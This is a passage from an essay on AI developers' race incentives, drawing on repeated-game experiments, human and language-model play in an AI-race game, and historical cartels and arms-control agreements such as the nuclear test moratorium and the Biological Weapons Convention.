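| 0.9 | 58% | 63% | 75% |

With practice, people learn to cooperate when the game is likely to continue and to defect when it is not. But even at δ = 0.75, well above the critical value of 0.5, more than a third of experienced subjects would defect in the first round. (The regressions fit a smooth curve, so they could not show a sudden jump at 0.5 even if there was one.)

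In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that cooperation falls to low levels as subjects gain experience if no equilibrium supports it, and that many subjects defect even when one does.

AI developers are probably most like subjects in their first match, because they cannot practise on other races beforehand. In the first match, raising δ from 0 to 0.9 increases cooperation only from 43 to 58 percent. The earliest experiments, which gave subjects a single match under each set of conditions, also found small effects. In Roth and Murnighan's 1978 study, cooperation rose from 19 to 36 percent as the chance of another round rose from about 10 to 90 percent. The effect looked much larger when subjects played several matches. Dal Bó found four times as much cooperation at δ = 0.75 as in single rounds. Executives can study game theory and the history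 of other industries, so they may not behave like novices, but they would still lack the direct experience of having lost a race.

### Doubt about the partner, and talking before play

A subject who fully understands the incentives may still defect out of fear that the partner will defect. The same problem arose in the running example, where at δ = 0.6 restraint was worth trying only if A thought there was at least a 50 percent chance that B played grim trigger.

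Economists call grim trigger risk-dominant if it does at least as well as always defecting when the partner is equally likely to do either. This requires

δ ≥ (T − R + P − S) / (T − S),

where S is the payoff of a lone cooperator. The threshold is 0.6 in the running example, compared with a critical discount factor of 0.5. Unlike the critical discount factor, it depends on how much a player loses by cooperating alone. If a quarter of lone restraint were worth −20 to a developer instead of 1, the critical discount factor would still be 0.5, but the risk-dominance threshold would rise to 0.83.

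Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, tested how cooperation changes with the payoff to a lone cooperator and with the chance to talk beforehand. In May 2022, 132 students at the University of Potsdam each played five matches, with a 75 percent chance after each round that the match would continue. Mutual cooperation paid each player 90 points, mutual defection 80 and lone defection 100. A lone cooperator got 70 points in some groups and 0 in others. Partners in some groups could also chat freely for a minute before each match.

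| | Cooperation in first rounds, no chat | Cooperation in first rounds, chat |
|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator gets 70 | 51% | 97% |
| Lone cooperator gets 0 | 22% | 78% |

The critical discount factor is 0.5 in all four groups, so it gives no reason to expect them to differ. The risk-dominance threshold does, because it is 0.67 when a lone cooperator gets 70 and 0.9 when a lone cooperator gets 0. The actual chance of another round is 0.75, which is above the first threshold but below the second.

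The chat was not binding, but it led subjects to expect more cooperation. In the last match, subjects without chat put the chance that their partner would cooperate at 41 percent when cooperating alone paid 70 and at 16 percent when it paid nothing. With chat, these figures were 82 and 69 percent.

Chat also changed the strategies subjects used. When a lone cooperator got nothing and partners could not talk, Andres estimates that 79 percent of subjects always defected. With chat, 13 percent did, while 54 percent played grim trigger and 28 percent played tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. The groups were small, and some of these shares have standard errors of almost 20 percentage points. In the easier game with chat, about 23 percent cooperated whatever their partner did, a strategy that would invite a breach if a developer were known to follow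 it.

This is encouraging for public statements like Amodei's, since a minute of cheap talk achieved more than a large change in the payoffs. But Andres cites an experiment by Boczoń and colleagues (2023) in which the benefit of talking faded once defection was the only equilibrium, so talk helps players settle on a good equilibrium only when one exists. Andres also allowed chat only before the first round, to stop subjects from renegotiating after a defection, whereas developers that can talk to reach a bargain can usually also talk after a defection and agree to skip the punishment.

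### Noisy evidence

In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) kept the payoffs fixed and varied what subjects learned about past choices. Some saw their partner's choices exactly, some saw a noisy public signal, and some saw noisy private signals. Subjects sustained cooperation in all three treatments. With noisy signals, they used more complex strategies and were more lenient, meaning slower to punish a sign of defection, which reduced the damage from false alarms.

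The result for private signals is the most striking because theory suggests that cooperation is very hard to sustain in that case. Grim trigger breaks down when only one player sees a warning, and the equilibria that theorists have constructed instead are too complex for a subject to find by chance, so people apparently cooperate using simpler strategies.

Leniency can be exploited. The public warning sign described earlier appears in 10 percent of quarters under restraint and 50 percent after a breach, so grim trigger leads to a mistaken race after ten quarters on average. Waiting for two warnings in a row extends that average to 110 quarters. But at δ = 0.9, a calculating rival would then race after every quarter without a warning and show restraint after every quarter with one. It would average about 11.9 a quarter, more than the 10 it could get from an honest bargain. Whether leniency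 works depends on how many players look for ways to exploit it, and a company with a strategy department and billions at stake is more likely to do so than a student earning 15 euros in an experiment.

### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a situation closer to that of AI developers. They recruited 471 participants online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against one other participant, both acting as companies developing a technology.

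In every round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, which makes nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned points in each round:

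| | Other plays safe | Other plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

A player who won or tied the race risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in it. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the treatment.

In every round, a player earns more by playing unsafe, whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players also earn more in a round than two safe ones, so the round is what game theorists call deadlock, not a prisoner's dilemma. It resembles the earlier case in which developers had no bargain to protect.

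The risk of a setback turns the whole race into a dilemma. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe expect 50 + 9 = 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe expect 50 + 18 = 68 points each before accounting for the risk, and 68(1 − p) after, where p is the maximum risk. Mutual safety therefore gives a higher expected score only if p exceeds about 13 percent.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against always safe |
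|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

When the maximum risk is 60 or 90 percent, a player facing a safe rival does worse by being unsafe throughout but much better by being unsafe once. A single unsafe choice in a nine-round race gives a lead of half a step, which is enough to win the whole prize. Even at a maximum risk of 90 percent, that choice carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the player expects about 99 points instead of the 59 from staying safe. The game is a harsh test of restraint because such a small lead wins the entire prize.

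After the first round, participants chose the unsafe option 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before the experiment that people would choose more safely at 90 percent than at 60, but participants did not. Participants' willingness to gamble, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

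The higher rate at 10 percent is hard to interpret because the researchers added that treatment later, and 69 percent of its participants were South African, compared with 23 and 43 percent in the other two. The difference is no longer statistically significant after controlling for nationality and other characteristics.

Participants responded more clearly to each other's choices than to the risk. In one of the paper's models, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the other player had just made one, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 70 percent. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed, and they caution that it may not be causal. But it is consistent with the tit-for-tat play common in repeated prisoner's dilemmas.

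The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were behind chose unsafe more often, but mainly after a round in which both players had chosen safe, and this result is statistically significant in only one of the two detailed models. Among players who had just chosen unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest that those who were behind chose unsafe less often. The effect of being behind is hard to isolate, partly because unsafe choices put players ahead, so many of the leaders were already inclined to choose unsafe.

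The threat of a lasting race requires players to answer unsafe play with unsafe play. Participants did this, but the experiment cannot show whether they meant it as punishment, because unsafe play also earned more in that round. They could copy each other so readily because the screen showed the rival's choice, progress and accumulated risk after every round, whereas a developer might have to wait months for the same information.

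The penalty was also private, unlike in a real AI race. A player who finished behind kept all the points from the rounds, however unsafe either player had been. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, this makes it attractive to start safe, copy the rival and stay half a step behind to avoid any setback. In a real race, a catastrophe caused by the leading AI developer would probably also harm the one in second place. That could make followers more eager to restrain the leader, or make them feel that their own caution was pointless.

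### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, August 2026) put seven language models into the same race and compared them with the human participants. Each model played against a copy of itself. Several are small, inexpensive versions, although the title refers to frontier models.

The last column of the table gives the opponent's last move's share in a statistical prediction of each unsafe choice after the first round. The other predictors were the player's own last move, the gap between the players, the maximum risk and the round number.

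| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds | Weight of the opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | 43% (misleading) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | 7% |
| People | 56% | 48% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 73–83% | 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% | 7% |

GPT-5.4-nano was unsafe about as often as people were, but it hardly reacted to its opponent. It is therefore a poor stand-in for a human player, because that reaction is what would deter a breach. Claude Opus 5's 43 percent is misleading because the model was almost always unsafe when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. Both copies did this, so the opponent's last move mostly reflected which treatment they were in.

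People also varied much more than any one model. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and human participants showed all eleven. Claude Opus 5 showed only two, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three. Some of the models' lack of variety must come from the design, because two copies of a model with the same instructions tend to act alike, whereas the human pairs were strangers.

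Fernández Domingos and Han also built an evolutionary model of the race, and Pham and colleagues used it as a benchmark for language models. At its main setting, the evolutionary model predicts unsafe play in 99 percent of choices when the maximum risk is 10 percent, 98 percent when it is 60 percent, and 2 percent when it is 90 percent. People's choices did not follow this pattern. Claude Opus 5 came close to the predictions at the 10 and 90 percent risk levels, but GPT-5-nano played unsafely in 12 to 15 percent of choices at every level.

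Adding players produced no clear trend in how often the models chose unsafely. In races between three, four and five copies of the same model, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions, so these figures are poor evidence about whether restraint is harder in a larger industry.

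It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail for only one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is small and not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 percent of the time. Small changes in how the game was presented also altered its play.

Telling a model that it represented an executive with a strong appetite for risk, instead of a very cautious one, raised its share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's own appetite for risk, measured before the race, was almost unrelated to how they played. A developer that asked one of these models how to respond to a rival's breach could probably get the answer it wanted by changing a sentence in the prompt.

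## Cartels and arms agreements without inspection

Companies and governments have kept unenforceable agreements for years, with far more to lose than the few euros a student risks against a stranger in a laboratory. Some of them left detailed records.

### A railway cartel and its price wars

From 1880 to 1886, the Joint Executive Committee, a cartel of three to five American railways, set the freight rate for grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast and allotted each member a share of the traffic. The cartel was legal because Congress had not yet passed the Sherman Act, but courts generally refused to enforce such agreements. The trade press published the cartel's rates and tonnage every week. Ruud's *shipping cartel*, a description of the data, says that the members reported these rates themselves, so a railway could give a shipper a secret discount and still report the official rate.

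In 1983 the economist Robert Porter used 328 weeks of these figures to test whether the cartel had switched between collusion and price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, describe and replicate his method. Porter doubted the trade press's reports of when members were keeping to the agreement, so he assumed that the railways charged either a high or a low markup over their costs, and estimated which better explained each week's rate, given the tonnage and the season. He rejected the alternative explanation that shifts in demand and costs alone accounted for the changes in rates.

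| Year | Weeks covered | Price-war weeks, trade press | Price-war weeks, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| 1881 | 52 | 37 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 4 | 11 |
| 1883 | 52 | 5 | 0 |
| 1884 | 52 | 30 | 19 |
| 1885 | 52 | 40 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 9 | 0 |
| Total | 328 | 125 | 82 |

The railways spent an estimated quarter of the period in price wars. Mariuzzo and Walsh's replication implies that rates were about 68 percent higher when the cartel held than during a price war, and that the railways carried about 37 percent less grain. With the trade press's dates for the price wars, the difference in rates is only about 36 percent. The estimated dates and the trade press's differ for at least 57 weeks, so outsiders could not reliably tell whether the cartel was holding, even though figures were published weekly.

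Unexpected changes in demand, rather than cheating, seem to have set off the price wars. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found that such changes led to wars, but found little sign that wars followed weeks in which one railway had carried an unusually large or small share of the grain. Mariuzzo and Walsh found the same with better data on demand, since the wars tended to follow mistaken forecasts of grain prices in New York. Both results fit Green and Porter's theory, in which firms start price wars after bad news even though they know nobody cheated, but Ellison claimed only "some support" for it.

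The cartel also faced a large competitor it could not control, the ships on the Great Lakes, which carried 95 percent of the corn by an estimate that Mariuzzo and Walsh cite. The ships were cheaper, but they took about three weeks where the railways took three days, and ice stopped them in winter. The railways could therefore collude over the fast service. New railways were a bigger problem. In six of the eight versions of the pricing equation in the replication, rates for a given tonnage were 26 to 33 percent lower after the Chicago and Atlantic entered in 1883 than in early 1880.

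### How cartels watch their members

The Sugar Institute, a trade association of American sugar refiners that the Supreme Court ruled against in 1936, put more effort into exchanging information than into making threats. Genesove and Mullin, in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange*, explain that it never fixed prices or set quotas, and that its Code of Ethics set rules of trade designed to make price cuts easy to detect. They also point out that a trade association has less power to audit its members than a company's head office has to audit a division, so much depended on what the refiners told each other.

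Genesove and Mullin (2001) studied the notes from the institute's weekly meetings. Refiners used the meetings to agree on what the rules meant, to explain in advance any move that might look like cheating, and to decide whether someone had cheated. Refiners did sometimes cheat, which never happens in Green and Porter's equilibrium. The others retaliated only mildly, often by offering the same concession, and a single breach did not end the arrangement. Mild retaliation was probably enough because a refiner could gain little from a discount that its rivals would hear about and match within weeks.

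The railway and refiner cartels were fairly typical in how long they lasted. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveyed many studies of cartels and found that they lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed within a year and others lasted for decades. Cheating ended some, but entry by new firms and disagreements over terms ended more. Firms that repeatedly formed a cartel often got better at bargaining, but the risk of new firms entering grew the longer prices stayed high.

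Successful cartels did not rely on punishment alone. Levenstein and Suslow describe joint sales agencies, regular reports to one another or to a third party, and a division of labour in which executives set policy while lower-level managers handled monitoring and day-to-day haggling. Firms much preferred these arrangements to price wars, which are expensive for all of them. In their later study, *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, 79 percent of the international cartels in the sample exchanged sales figures to catch cheating, and about a third had a scheme for payments between members.

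The same study found that cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand changed were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. It concludes that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Firms punish when the cartel is already in trouble, so this does not prove that punishment destroys cartels. But it is discouraging for a bargain enforced only by the threat of a race.

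Patience mattered too, although the studies disagree about how to measure it. *Breaking up is Hard to Do* found that changes in individual firms' discount rates affected how long a cartel lasted, but market interest rates did not. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015) examined more than 500 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that breakups were more likely when real interest rates were high. *The JEC Revisited* (2009) attributes the railway cartel's frequent breakdowns to debt. It compares the railways with express companies in the same period, which were all creditors and whose cartel never broke down. An AI developer that borrows heavily to build data centres is more like the railways, though two cartels in different businesses are weak evidence that debt makes the difference.

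Levenstein and Suslow warn that these samples are far from random. Prosecutors chose some of them, and nobody knows how the cartels they missed differ from the ones they caught. The bias could be large. Suppose half of all cartels would collapse after one year and the other half after ten. If prosecutors had a 10 percent chance each year of finding any cartel that still existed, they would catch 10 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second, so long-lived cartels would make up about 87 percent of the record. But the cartels that hid best, which may have lasted longest, would be missing from it. Duration is also a poor measure of success, because some cartels survived for years on paper without much effect on prices.

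### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

In the autumn of 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while their diplomats negotiated a treaty in Geneva. They had no binding agreement and admitted no inspectors. Each side relied on its own instruments, including aircraft that collected radioactive dust and stations that recorded pressure waves and earth tremors. These made an atmospheric explosion very hard to hide, but a small underground one could pass for an earthquake, and much of the argument in Geneva was about this problem.

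The pause survived several shocks. The Soviet Union tested twice in the first days of November 1958, after the other two had stopped. The Americans detected the explosions but kept to the pause. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to give notice first. France, which had never joined the pause, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Scientists at Los Alamos also secretly ran dozens of experiments with nuclear yields smaller than a pound of TNT. The American government did not count these as tests, but the Soviet government might have if it had known about them.

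On 30 August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. It set off its first explosion two days later and more than 50 by early November, including the largest in history. The United States responded with an underground test within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion, but its laboratories were not ready for a full programme of atmospheric tests, which began only in late April 1962.

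The Americans knew of the breach at once but took nearly eight months to match it. A slow response, like slow detection, gives a cheat more time to race alone. A large test series also takes months to prepare, and the Soviet Union did much of that work before the announcement, while it still appeared to be keeping the pause. With the running payoffs and a quarterly δ of 0.9, an eight-month delay would not have made a breach profitable. A change in Soviet payoffs more likely explains the breach. In 1961 the two sides were close to a military confrontation over Berlin, and the Soviet military had new warheads to test.

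In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could detect from a distance. The treaty left underground tests legal; a ban on those would have required inspectors.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had renounced its programme in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly through a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By most accounts, the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

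Foreign governments could see very little of this. Satellites photographed the buildings, but a factory that grows anthrax for weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The American government said publicly in 1980 that it suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible for years because anthrax occurs in livestock. Much stronger evidence came in 1989, 14 years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

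The Soviet Union faced accusations and, after Pasechnik's defection, private pressure from the American and British governments, but no country responded with a biological arms race. The United States had given up biological weapons largely because it thought they added little to its nuclear arsenal. Racing was therefore not its best reply to a breach, and the Soviet government had little reason to fear that it would race. Even a credible threat would have come too late to deter most governments. With the running payoffs, a threat of punishment after a 14-year lag deters only a state whose annual discount factor is at least 0.95.

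Soviet officials may have believed that the Americans were secretly cheating too. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, later wrote that he and his colleagues had been convinced of it. A government that cannot check on its rival can assume the rival is cheating when that assumption justifies its own violations.

The historical record probably makes such treaties look more effective than they were. Historians know the extent of the Soviet programme largely because insiders talked, and a state whose scientists kept quiet would appear to have complied. Governments also tend to sign agreements they expect to hold, or ones that give up weapons they hardly want. When talks failed because nobody could see a way to check compliance, they left no broken treaty to count. However, the record also omits tacit restraint that governments never announced, some of which may have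 worked.

### Why inspection is hard to accept

Both arrangements would have been stronger with inspectors, but the Soviet Union resisted intrusive inspection throughout the Cold War, calling it a cover for spying. Coe and Vaynman (2020) take that objection seriously in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They find arming puzzling for the same reason as war, because rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome and save the expense, yet arms control has been very rare. They argue that a deal needs monitoring that reveals enough about a state's arming to assure compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. If even the least intrusive inspection that would catch a breach also shows a rival where and how to attack, no level of inspection is acceptable, and the two sides arm. Their basic model allows only one side to arm, but an appendix shows that the main results hold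 when both can.

The same thing can happen between AI developers. Suppose a developer that races alone for three months normally has a 3 percent chance of winning a decisive lead, but a 6 percent chance if its staff have spent a year as inspectors studying its rival's training methods. Every breach is now visible, but 6 percent is above the earlier limit of 5.6 percent, so the developer still has an incentive to breach.

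Better technology may not remove this obstacle. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) considers tools such as small satellites and AI systems that process intelligence. These tools make compliance easier to check, but they can also make espionage more effective, so an agreement may become harder to reach. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses. They argue that states need closer monitoring when the two uses are hard to tell apart, and that monitoring exposes more when the technology is used throughout the economy. AI computing has both problems, since the same chips can train a new model or run a hospital's chatbot.

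Cartels mostly avoid this difficulty. A sugar refiner could report its sales every week without revealing how it refined sugar. But an AI developer's training records could help its rivals, as Anthropic argued when it redacted METR's evidence. An evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting only on compliance, much as accounting firms did for some cartels, but the developers would have to trust it.

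### How AI developers compare

| | How soon others knew | Lasting advantage from a breach | Parties | What a breach could win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway cartel | Within weeks, unless a discount stayed secret | Hardly any | 3 to 5 railways | Extra freight |
| Sugar Institute | Usually within weeks | Hardly any | Most American cane refiners | Extra orders |
| Test moratorium | Within days for large tests | Test data | 3 states, with France outside | Better warheads |
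| Biological Weapons Convention | After more than a decade | Stocks and know-how | Dozens of states at first | A secret weapon of doubtful use |
| AI developers | Same day for releases, months or longer for training | A better model, which may help build the next | A few leaders and many followers | Anything from some months of extra sales to permanent dominance |

An agreement to limit releases would resemble the part of the nuclear test moratorium that worked. An agreement to limit training or internal use would be closer to the Biological Weapons Convention, though AI companies leak far more information than Soviet weapons institutes did, and their staff often change employers.

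A lead is much harder to undo in AI than in freight. A railway that undercut its rivals for a month carried more grain that month but then entered the price war on roughly equal terms, so the cartel could punish it and then return to the agreed prices. The Soviet Union kept what it learned from its nuclear tests in 1961, and the United States could respond only by learning as much from its own. AI developers could be in a worse position than the nuclear powers were, because a model may help to build its successor.

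Having few leading developers makes restraint easier to sustain. Levenstein and Suslow report that collusion is easier in concentrated industries, and that cartels with many members almost always relied on a trade association. But the entry of new competitors was among the most common causes of cartel failure, and it could come much sooner in AI. A new railway had to lay track, and ships on the Great Lakes never became as fast as trains. Developers outside a pacing agreement are only months behind and keep improving, so they could reach the frontier in well under the five years that an average cartel lasted.

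AI differs from all four cases in how much a developer might gain from a breach. No railway or refiner could have captured its market for good with one secret price cut, and neither superpower could have disarmed the other with what it learned from a few months of tests. These parties always expected to face their rivals again. Wiseman's study describes a better precedent for a breach that might win outright, the steamboat war of the 1820s, which ended only when one line collapsed.
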